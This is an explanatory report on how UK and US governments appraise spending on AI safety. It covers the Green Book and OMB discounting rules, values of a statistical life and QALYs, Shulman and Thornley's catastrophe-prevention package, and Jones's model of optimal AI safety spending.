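# Cost-benefit appraisal of government spending on AI safety

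## How governments appraise spending, and what AI safety money buys

Cost-benefit appraisal assesses a proposal's costs, benefits and risks before a government commits money to it. In the United Kingdom, officials follow the Green Book, HM Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, policy and regulation. American officials use two circulars from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the President's office that oversees federal spending and rule-making. Circular A-94 covers spending programmes and Circular A-4 covers regulation. Under both countries' rules, officials should express as many of a proposal's effects as they can in money, adjust for when those effects arrive, and compare the total with the cost.

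AI safety spending is public money for research, testing, standards and oversight meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. It is harder to appraise than a new road, which carries traffic within a few years that anyone can count. Supporters say its main benefit is a small reduction in the chance of a very large disaster, such as someone using an AI system to make a biological weapon or people losing control of AI systems. If no such disaster happens, nobody can be certain whether the spending prevented one.

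### What the money buys

Most government spending on AI safety pays for skilled people and computing time. Staff at a government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, check frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose AI systems) for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards. Research grants support work that no product needs yet, such as methods for telling whether a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Standards writers define what counts as a competent test or a secure data centre, so that buyers, insurers and regulators can refer to the same document. An incident response team collects reports of failures, works out what went wrong and warns others who run similar systems.

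AI companies already do some of this at their own expense, so an official has to explain why public money should add to it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* lists five market failures that economists often accept as reasons for a government to act. Four of them fit fairly well, while the fifth, market power, is less relevant. Safety from a national disaster is a public good, like flood defences, because nobody can exclude a person who did not pay, and one person's protection takes nothing from another's. A published testing method is also a public good, since rival developers can use it for free. The second failure is an externality, because a developer whose system causes a catastrophe loses at most the value of the company, and other people bear the rest of the harm. The third is poor information, since customers and ministers mostly have to trust what a model's maker tells them about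 it. The fourth is the difficulty of co-ordination, since a company that delays a release for three more months of testing may lose customers to one that does not.

These arguments justify a role for government, but not necessarily government spending. If the problem is that developers do not bear the harm they might cause, a liability law or a requirement that companies test their systems at their own expense may do more than a grant. The case for spending looks stronger when it produces knowledge that everyone can use.

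### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs £100 million a year for ten years, or £1 billion in all. Suppose it lowers the chance of an AI disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, and that the disaster would kill everyone in a country of 70 million people, roughly the population of the UK. Suppose also that the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This value is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 0.01 points, and the £100 million is not any agency's actual budget.

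The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Here the programme either averts the disaster or makes no difference to it:

0.0001 × 70,000,000 + 0.9999 × 0 = 7,000 deaths avoided

At £2 million each, those 7,000 deaths come to £14 billion. The total is the same whether the chance of disaster falls from 1% to 0.99% or from 10% to 9.99%.

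Present value is what a future cost or benefit is worth today after discounting. To find it, as a White House brief on discounting explains, one divides the future amount by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. The UK's headline rate is now 3%, down from 3.5%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November. At that rate £100 that arrives in ten years is worth:

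£100 ÷ 1.03^10 = £74 today

The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of benefits divided by the present value of costs. With discounting left out for the moment, the programme's ratio is:

£14 billion ÷ £1 billion = 14

At a 3% discount rate, the £1 billion cost has a present value of about £879 million if the first payment is due immediately. Discounting the benefit is harder because it requires specifying when the disaster would otherwise have happened.

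### The steps of a Green Book appraisal

UK departments and their arm's length bodies must follow the Green Book when they develop proposals that involve significant public spending, and officials should also use it for regulation. HM Treasury divides the work into four stages: rationale and objectives, a longlist of options, detailed appraisal of a shortlist, and the choice of a preferred option.

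In the first stage, officials set out a theory of change, meaning the chain of cause and effect from money to result. In the example programme, salaries and computing time (inputs) would produce test reports and research papers (outputs). These would lead developers to repair faults or ministers to stop a dangerous release, which would lower the chance of disaster (the outcome). The early links are easy to document, but nearly all of the £14 billion depends on the last one, and the guidance explicitly says that officials should not simply assert it.

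Objectives must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. "Cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 points" is not measurable, because nobody could check in year ten whether it had happened. An official would probably choose an output instead, such as testing every frontier model before its release in the UK. HM Treasury prefers objectives that name outcomes, but it accepts outputs where a higher-level programme has already established the need for them. For example, the appraisal of a new railway signalling system does not have to justify the line. By the same reasoning, a testing laboratory inside a wider AI safety programme need not show how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe itself. At a higher level, however, someone still has to defend the claim about probability, or ministers have to settle it as a matter of policy.

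Officials then describe business as usual, the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue. The common name for this, the do-nothing baseline, is a little misleading, since in the Treasury's words it "does not mean doing nothing". In the AI case it includes the companies' own safety teams, the work of other governments' institutes, and whatever existing public bodies would do within their present budgets. Results that would have happened anyway are called deadweight and don't count, so the 0.01 points in the example must be the reduction beyond what all that other effort would achieve. The programme will look better than it is if the baseline is too pessimistic, and worse if it is too optimistic. Large errors are possible in either direction because nobody has observed the risk.

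For the longlist, the Treasury recommends (but does not require) that officials break each option into five choices and rate every possibility green, amber or red. For AI safety the choices might go like this:

| Choice | Possibilities for an AI safety programme |
|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models only, or every widely used model |
| Solution | A public laboratory, research grants, a legal duty to test |
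| Delivery | Civil servants, universities, private contractors |
| Implementation | A pilot first, phased growth, or full scale at once |
| Funding | General taxation, or a levy on developers |

Appraisers recombine the surviving options into a shortlist of about five. Business as usual always stays on the list as a benchmark. The others are a "do minimum" that just meets the objective, a preferred way forward, and a more and a less ambitious version of that preferred option. This step matters more for AI safety than it may seem, because when the loss at stake is a whole country, a single programme will nearly always look good compared with doing nothing. Ministers can learn more about what the second half of the money would buy by comparing, say, a testing laboratory alone with a laboratory plus research grants.

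The appraisal counts costs and benefits to UK society as a whole, not just to the public purse. If the example programme also required AI companies to spend £200 million on co-operating with tests, that sum would be added to the £1 billion as a social cost, and the benefit-cost ratio would fall from 14 to 11.7. HM Treasury also asks for the return on public sector cost, which is the benefits minus the private costs, divided by the public cost alone. In this example, it would be 13.8. Any delay to useful AI products would also count as a social cost, though it would be harder to estimate.

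"UK society" means residents of the United Kingdom, with narrow exceptions such as overseas aid. In a British appraisal, a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would therefore count as about 70 million deaths. Other countries with similar rules would also count only their own people, and each would undervalue protection that all of them share, so governments would face the same public-good problem as companies.

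The Treasury wants officials to monetise effects where they can, quantify them where they cannot, and describe the rest in words. It gives national security as an example of something that is generally hard to monetise, and a minister might well defend AI safety spending on that ground, among others. Where the main benefit has no money value, officials may use cost-effectiveness analysis, which puts only the costs into pounds and compares options by what each delivers for its cost. The choice of method therefore determines whether a figure like £14 billion appears in the business case. The Treasury recommends cost-benefit analysis, and officials can put a money value on preventing deaths if that is the programme's purpose.

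Officials remove general inflation from all money figures and then discount them. In the February 2026 text's example, a benefit of £1,000 in year five is worth £842 after discounting at the old rate of 3.5%; at 3% it would be worth £863. In that text, effects on life and health were discounted at a lower rate, 1.5%, which matters when the benefit is deaths avoided. Officials must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of plans to understate costs and delays and overstate benefits.

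Finally, officials test how much the answer depends on uncertain inputs. A switching value is the value of an uncertain input at which a proposal just breaks even. The example programme costs £1 billion, so at £2 million a life it has to avert 500 expected deaths to break even. In a population of 70 million, that is a cut in risk of about 0.0007 percentage points. Officials can then ask ministers whether the programme is likely to achieve at least a fourteenth of what its supporters expect, a question ministers have some hope of answering. Switching values also help with effects that have no price. Officials work out what the effect would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then argue about whether that value is plausible.

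### What the ratio is for

A benefit-cost ratio of 14 is not decisive under the current guidance. The Chancellor announced a review of the Green Book in January 2025, after years of complaint that it held back investment outside London and the south-east. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), one of the review's six findings was that decision makers relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios. Another was that the guidance dealt badly with transformational change, or projects that alter how a whole system works. The Treasury published a new edition in February 2026, more than 40% shorter than the old one. HM Treasury's page for *The Green Book*, which dates from 2013, records a further update on 28 October 2026 for the new approach to discounting.

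The 2026 edition defines value for money as a balanced judgement based on the monetised figures, the effects without a price, the cost to the public sector, the distribution of gains and losses, the risks, and how well the option meets its objectives. An appraisal summary table sets these side by side for ministers. Officials should not reject a proposal because its ratio falls below a threshold such as two. Even a ratio below one can represent value for money if the unpriced benefits are large, although HM Treasury adds that such proposals should face rigorous scrutiny. Webster's article on what the changes mean for London, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), describes the ratios as aids to judgement, not decision rules.

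A department could defend an AI testing programme on grounds of national security even if its monetised benefits were modest. But it could not claim a hospital's money because the programme had a ratio of 14 and the hospital a ratio of 3, since the Treasury allows ratios to compare only different ways of meeting the same objective. Much of the popular argument about catastrophic risk relies on the kind of comparison the Treasury rules out, that a pound spent on reducing the risk would save more expected lives than any rival use. Under the Green Book, ministers decide the split between hospitals and AI safety through the spending review, and appraisal is then used to find the best way to spend AI safety's share.

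### The American rules in late 2026

OMB rewrote both of its circulars in November 2023, and the Trump administration has since withdrawn both rewrites. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, issued by OMB's director, Vought (2025), on 8 April 2025, revoked the 2023 version of the circular for spending programmes with immediate effect and reinstated the version of 29 October 1992. An agency appraising a federal AI safety programme in late 2026 therefore works from a 34-year-old text.

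OMB revises the interest rates in Appendix C of A-94 every year. The March 2026 revision, *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026), gives a real rate of 2.0% for 30-year projects. These rates apply to lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analysis, but expressly not to benefit-cost analysis of public investment, for which the 1992 text prescribes 7%. An American official who calculates expected deaths avoided per dollar may therefore discount a programme at a very different rate from one who converts those deaths into dollars.

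Circular A-4 has a different legal basis, a 1993 executive order that requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations. The circular, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued on 17 September 2003, explains how to do this. *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (OMB, 2023) replaced that text. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, thought two decades of new research had made a substantial update worthwhile. The revision lasted about fourteen months. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, dates its withdrawal to January 2025, when Executive Order 14192 reinstated the 2003 version.

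The 2003 text has agencies discount at both 3% and 7%, whereas the 2023 text had 2%. The difference is large for any benefit that comes late. The Biden White House's brief defending the change to 2% uses the example of a health benefit worth $4,500 in 40 years, which is worth about $300 today at 7%. The same formula gives a little over $2,000 at 2%.

Executive Order 14192 also requires agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one and to find savings that more than offset the new rule's cost. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this in effect replaces a benefit-cost test for new rules with a comparison of costs alone. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration's two-for-one rule also left out benefits. In practice, this favors government spending on AI safety over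 regulation. If Washington pays to test frontier models, the avoided catastrophe can count in full under A-94. If it orders companies to do the same testing themselves, an agency may still report that benefit under A-4, but even a very large benefit does not help the rule meet the ten-for-one requirement. British officials would use the Green Book in either case.

### Three strains on the method

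AI safety spending has three features that ordinary proposals mostly lack: tiny probabilities, long horizons, and effects too large for ordinary prices.

HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value of a cost or benefit. In the worked example, the most likely benefit is zero, because the programme makes no difference to the outcome in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. But the Treasury also lets officials use an expected value as the central estimate, which gives £14 billion. Two officials could therefore follow the same guidance and report benefit-cost ratios of 0 and 14. The Treasury recognises the difficulty and asks officials to consider tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. It warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture these risks, and acknowledges that estimating probabilities is often subjective. Officials have no records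 of AI catastrophes on this scale to base an estimate on.

The standard time horizon is 60 years for infrastructure and ten years for regulations and most other proposals. If officials appraise a testing body over ten years, they leave out the benefit of any disaster it would prevent in year fifteen. Research and development is on the Treasury's list of proposals that may have significant effects beyond 60 years, and a department can agree a longer period for those. A programme that mixes testing with research could plausibly be given either the ten-year horizon or the longer one. The longer the period, the more the result depends on the discount rate.

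The size of the loss is another problem. People reveal how much they value safety by trading small amounts of money for small reductions in risk, and the £2 million is a price of that kind. Multiplying it by 70 million gives a loss of £140 trillion, more than forty times what the UK produces in a year. No population could pay that, and it is doubtful what the number means. Economists call an effect non-marginal when it is large enough to change total consumption, growth or survival, so that today's prices no longer measure its value. HM Treasury tells officials to leave changes in GDP out of the comparison of options, on the reasonable ground that most proposals are too small to move the economy. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK actuaries' professional body, asks whether tools designed for incremental decisions are sufficient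 for projects meant to drive fundamental change. Its examples include net zero and major infrastructure, after which there would still be an economy in which to measure the results.

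## Putting a value on a small cut in the risk of mass death

The worked example priced each of 7,000 expected deaths at £2 million, for a total of £14 billion. The £2 million is not a judgement of what a person is worth, and HM Treasury tells officials not to use it in emergencies or rescues.

Suppose a council offers a town of 10,000 people a safety measure that would lower each resident's chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and suppose each resident would pay £200 for it. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That sum is the value of a statistical life, so called because nobody can say in advance whose death the measure will prevent. British officials call the same quantity the value of a prevented fatality.

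The programme in the worked example also lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is about the size of change that researchers usually ask people to value. At £200 each, 70 million people would pay £14 billion for this reduction, so an analyst can reach that figure without putting a price on the end of a country. The programme costs about £14 per person, which is 7% of £200, so it would break even if it cut the risk by about 7 in a million.

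### Where the official figures come from

One way to estimate the value is to look at how people trade money against safety. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays £200 a year more than an otherwise similar job, the workers who take it are accepting £2 million per expected death. Purchases of smoke alarms, bicycle helmets and airbags show how much people will pay to reduce their risk. The method assumes that people know the risks they face. Workers in dangerous jobs may not, or they may have few other offers or mind danger less than most people do.

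Surveys avoid those problems by asking people what they would pay, but few people have a settled view on the difference between a risk of 3 in 100,000 and one of 5 in 100,000. Some give much the same answer when the researcher doubles the risk reduction, a fault economists call scope insensitivity.

HM Treasury prefers evidence from behaviour and accepts surveys only where robust behavioural evidence is missing, but the official British figure comes from a survey. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, by Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, traces it to a very small sample of the public in the 1990s (167 people, by one count). Critics have argued that the survey team set aside an earlier, sensible round of answers that would have put the value about ten times higher, at £16 million to £22 million. The scoping study recommends a new survey. According to a ministerial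 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, a cross-government group is developing plans to act on the study's recommendations.

The 1990s research gave a value of £1 million in 1997 prices, which officials later updated to £1.6 million in 2010 prices. The Department for Transport publishes the current value in the UK government's *TAG data book*, a set of standard tables for transport appraisal, and the Green Book refers other departments to it. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, takes the department's figure for the previous year and raises it in line with economic growth, according to its *Safety Risk Management*. Inflation since 2010 alone would raise £1.6 million above £2 million, so the £2 million in the worked example is a low, round figure.

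American figures are several times higher. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* gives the US Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services both used slightly more than $12 million that year. Later inflation and income growth would raise these values. Part of the gap exists because Americans are richer than Britons. Some of it is probably due to method, since American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones on surveys.

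At the American value, the worked example's ratio would be about 60 instead of 14. This more than fourfold difference between two governments' values would matter a lot for a road scheme that barely breaks even, but it is one of the smaller uncertainties for AI safety, because guesses about the probability can easily differ by far more.

### The case for a $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley use these values to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Advocates of such spending often appeal to longtermism, a concern for humanity's distant future. On one common version, extinction would be an overwhelming loss mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave those people out. Many voters reject the premise, and the argument would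 also justify extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction, a policy no democratic government could sustain. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so the spending it justifies seldom costs them much more than that.

Their risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

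The benefit, however, depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, and they have no data on that. They say their package would cut the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To explain this claim, they imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and they claim the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but the thought experiment only clarifies what the 0.1 points mean and gives no reason to believe the figure.

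From there the steps are the same as in the British example, except that an American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is 5/9 instead of certain. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe is therefore a cut of at least 0.055 points in each person's risk of death:

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 deaths avoided

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

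The last line assumes that the government pays everything at the start, gets the benefit only after ten years, and discounts at 7%. Even so, the benefit exceeds the cost, which they put at $400 billion. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved among Americans would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only those people reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

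Most of these inputs are cautious on purpose, and Shulman and Thornley also give figures that they consider more reasonable:

| Input or result | Cautious version | Less cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Present value of benefits | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
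| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 | 20 |

The ratio rises about twelvefold. The higher value of life accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the lower discount rate for about 1.5. The remaining factor of five comes from a judgement that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 points, more than a quarter of the 1.85% that Shulman and Thornley assign to the decade. That is a lot to expect from this package, because about $300 billion of an itemised $320 billion goes to pandemics, against up to $10 billion for AI and $10 billion for nuclear risk. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics contribute only about 0.3 points of risk per decade. Shulman and Thornley say this understates the risk from pandemics, since Ord's 3% covers only those that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. But unless it understates the risk a great deal, the $20 billion for AI and nuclear war would have to produce a large share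 of the 0.5-point cut.

### One shared risk instead of many separate ones

People learn how much they value safety from dangers that strike one person or a few people at a time. In the worked example, either all 70 million die together or nobody does. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about their own survival, because a 1 in 10,000 chance is the same whether or not their neighbours share it. On that view, the £200 still applies.

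Few people are like that, and most of the ways a shared death differs from an individual one seem to raise the value. A parent who dies in a car crash can expect the children to live on and inherit the savings. Extinction leaves no heirs, so savings are worth less and people have more reason to spend them on safety. It would also destroy things that nobody's £200 was meant to cover, such as a language, a body of law and every later generation. An appraiser has to be careful about adding such motives, though, because what parents would pay to protect their children overlaps with the £200 already entered for each child.

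Dread may also raise the value. Shulman and Thornley note that the Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They suggest the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. They do not extend this to AI disasters, and doing so would be difficult without knowing how such a disaster would kill people.

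Other considerations lower the value. A road safety scheme that averts 7,000 expected deaths will almost certainly save thousands of people, but the AI programme has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of saving nobody, so a minister who dislikes wasting money might reasonably pay less for it. Separate deaths also cause grief to surviving families, which a disaster that killed everyone would not.

There is little direct evidence on how to value a small cut in the risk of mass death. The rail industry faces a milder version of the problem because one crash can kill many passengers. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, describe how RSSB began with an accident that kills a single adult passenger who was behaving responsibly. After considering the evidence and the ethics, RSSB valued preventing that death the same as preventing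 a death on the road, then about £1.4 million. That decision covers one death at a time. Officials who apply the road figure to extinction are assuming that the value per death does not depend on how many people die together. This is a defensible default, but the resulting value is probably too low.

The default rate holds only when the change in each person's risk is small. At that rate, a programme that lowered the risk by ten percentage points would be worth £200,000 to every resident, which is more than many of them own.

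### The lower prices used in health care

Health officials measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, generally valued a QALY at £20,000 to £30,000, while the Department of Health and Social Care used the Green Book's £70,000 when it appraised policies. If the state will not pay more than £30,000 for a year of a patient's life, it seems odd to spend on AI safety as though a year were worth more than twice as much.

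If each of the 7,000 people saved in the worked example lives another 40 years in good health, the programme saves 280,000 life years before discounting.

| Price used | Value of the benefit | Benefit-cost ratio | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million per death | £14 billion | 14 | 7 in a million |
| £70,000 per life year | £19.6 billion | 19.6 | 5 in a million |
| £30,000 per life year | £8.4 billion | 8.4 | 12 in a million |
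| £20,000 per life year | £5.6 billion | 5.6 | 18 in a million |

The programme passes at every price, though at NICE's lower figure it has to achieve two and a half times as much as at £2 million a death. The American package has a smaller margin. American researchers often cite $50,000 per QALY, but Shulman and Thornley say this figure has no particular justification and nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and growth alone would raise it above $100,000. Their cautious calculation gives a benefit of $412 billion at $100,000 per QALY, just above the cost. At $50,000 the benefit would be half that and the package as a whole would fail, although they believe many of its measures would still pass.

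They are right that these thresholds are poor measures of what people would pay for a longer life. But a threshold can still help a health service with a fixed budget estimate what it gives up when it funds something new. If treatments provide one QALY for every £20,000 to £30,000 spent, taking £1 billion from them means patients lose between 33,000 and 50,000 QALYs. A finance minister choosing between hospitals and AI safety needs to know that loss, which can't be worked out from people's willingness to pay. In the example, the 280,000 life years gained outweigh the loss, but only because the example assumes that the spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points.

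Even the Green Book's values are not quite consistent, since 40 years of life at £70,000 a year comes to £2.8 million, while its figure for a death is £2 million. Chilton and colleagues show that a single value per death and a single value per life year cannot both hold for people of every age, so projects that use different measures will value safety inconsistently. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* sets out a way to derive all three measures from what people would pay for gains in life expectancy, which would at least make the measures consistent with one another.

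### The average pound and the last pound

The ratio for a whole package is an average, so it can hide a lot of waste. Suppose the first £500 million of the worked example does nearly all the good and the second £500 million lowers the risk by only 3 in a million. The second half then averts 210 expected deaths, worth £420 million, which is less than the £500 million it costs. The programme as a whole still has a ratio of 14, so a government that looks only at the total will overspend.

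One critic made this objection when a draft of the chapter appeared on an online forum. A package can be divided by type of measure or by increments of spending, and the critic reasoned that if it barely passes on average and its parts vary much, the weaker parts must fail. An American government that followed the rules would therefore fund a smaller package. Shulman and Thornley's chapter gives a further reason to expect this, because it shows that one measure can reduce the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is added second removes only 0.25.

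Thornley accepted that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with this, but replied that the package passes narrowly only because the assumptions are so cautious. He and Shulman had rounded the cost up from $320 billion to $400 billion, put all of it at the start and all of the benefit at the end, used the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, and ignored every catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people. He thought it plausible that each measure would pass separately with more reasonable inputs. This exchange led to the less cautious figures, with their ratio of 20.

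The reply weakens the objection, because a package with an average of 20 can contain much weaker parts that still pass. But it relies on the cut of 0.5 points and doesn't show how that cut divides among the measures. The pandemic measures have independent support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost. Shulman and Thornley can also support their starting risk with the historical rate of roughly one such pandemic a century, but there is no comparable record for AI safety.

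AI's share of the cost, however, is small. On the cautious assumptions, cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion on AI would break even if it lowered that risk by about 15 in a million. An official could fund the AI work on that basis and reject most of the rest of the package, or do the reverse. The combined ratio does not help with either choice. Even the AI spending would need to be assessed in parts, since the first testing laboratory probably achieves more than the fifth.

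### Whose lives count

The Green Book counts only effects on UK residents, expressly excluding visitors and "potential residents", so it leaves out most of the harm from a global disaster. If the disaster in the worked example would kill everyone on Earth, cutting its probability by 1 in 10,000 would avert about 800,000 expected deaths. A UK appraisal would count 7,000 of them, less than 1%.

The omission does not change the decision in this case, because 7,000 deaths are enough to justify the spending. Governments of smaller countries would decide differently. At the same value per life, the same programme would have a benefit-cost ratio of 1 for a country of 5 million people, about the size of New Zealand, and less than 0.1 for Iceland. Their citizens would get as much protection as Britain's, whoever paid.

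With 70 million people valued at £2 million each, and everything else as in the cautious version, the American package would bring Britain a benefit of about £40 billion, against a cost of roughly £300 billion. The critic of the draft estimated that the benefit to Britain fell short by a factor of about 25. On these numbers the factor is closer to eight, which still rules the package out. Britain would be unlikely to buy a package that large, however. The AI part alone would cost about £7.5 billion and would break even for Britain if it lowered the risk by about 0.02 points.

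The obvious remedy is for countries to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. The critic replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a counterexample. American analysts had found that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals was worth it for the United States even if it acted alone, and more so if others joined. This precedent suggests that countries can agree on measures that a large country would fund anyway, but it is weaker evidence for the $1 trillion measure, which no country would start alone.

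A government could instead count foreign lives directly. Shulman and Thornley see a moral case for this and note that the Biden administration set a precedent by including harm to people in other countries when it priced carbon emissions. Officials would then have to choose a value for those lives. People in poor countries can pay less for safety, so values based on local willingness to pay would give their deaths less weight. A single value for everyone would avoid this but would no longer reflect what they would pay.

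Counting foreigners also changes the comparison with aid. Some charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. In the worked example, the AI safety programme costs about £143,000 per British death avoided, which is far more, but if the disaster would be global, it costs £1,250 per death avoided anywhere, which is less. Sceptics who ask why anyone would spend millions per life on AI safety instead of giving to these charities are counting foreigners for the charities but not for the AI programme. Their stronger objection is that the charities' results are much more certain.

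The value of a statistical life measures what living people would pay to reduce their own risk, so it leaves out the future people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. This may not change the decision on most AI safety work, because the same spending protects both living and future people. It matters for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive now. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save very few of today's citizens, so it would fail an ordinary appraisal.

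Shulman and Thornley would take future generations into account by counting what people today would pay, for moral reasons, to protect them. American agencies have occasionally counted this kind of altruism. The Department of Justice, for instance, once included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. A standard objection is that people who care about their neighbours care about their neighbours' tax bills as well as their safety, and the two roughly cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not have to pay for a refuge built today. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on them.

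The critic thought this too timid, arguing that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, and that a government can care about future generations without demanding vast sacrifices from the present one. Thornley agreed that there are more moderate longtermist arguments like these, but objected that a government cannot use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove for each $1 billion it costs. A government could work this out from the public's willingness to pay, if somebody measured it. If people in Britain were willing to pay an average of £5 a year each, the total would be £350 million a year, three and a half times the annual cost of the programme in the worked example.

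## Economic models of how much to spend

The worked example uses one estimate of what the money does, which is that £1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. That is enough to appraise the whole programme, which has a benefit-cost ratio of 14, but not to find the best total budget. For that, an economist needs to know how much risk remains at every level of spending, because spending should stop when the last pound produces exactly one pound of benefit. With 70 million people and a value of £2 million per death prevented, this happens when another £1 million lowers the risk by about 7 in a billion.

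Nobody has measured that curve for AI safety, so economists who want a budget have to assume its shape.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a typical American of about 40 who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and anyone who survives it lives out a normal life. AI arrives whatever this person decides. In the basic version, future generations count for nothing. The person chooses safety spending, x, to make this sum as large as possible:

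u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the satisfaction it brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Consumption and safety spending must add up to income, so the best x is the one at which a dollar is worth the same in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones then rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

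s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones values a life at $10 million, roughly the US value of a statistical life. This is about 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. An elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1% then give 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

This shortcut treats the elasticity as a fixed number, when it really depends on how much people already spend. For a full solution Jones assumes a formula for the risk (simplified here by setting the population to one):

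δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how fast spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount lowers it below 0.5%.

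### Solving the baseline case by hand

The person has 40 years left today but only 30 when the danger comes, so Jones reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting at about 1% a year brings it to 122. Jones also assumes that a person who consumes twice as much gets a quarter of the satisfaction from an extra dollar. With these numbers the condition becomes:

2^(10s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

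The 4.23 is the product of the ten years, the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693, used because a year's GDP halves the removable risk), the removable risk (0.005), and the value of life (122). The equation can be solved by trial and error. At s = 10%, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3.4, so more spending is worthwhile. At s = 20%, they are 4 and 2.7, so spending is too high. The two sides are equal at s = 15.8%, the answer Jones reports. Americans would spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, and the risk would fall to 0.67%.

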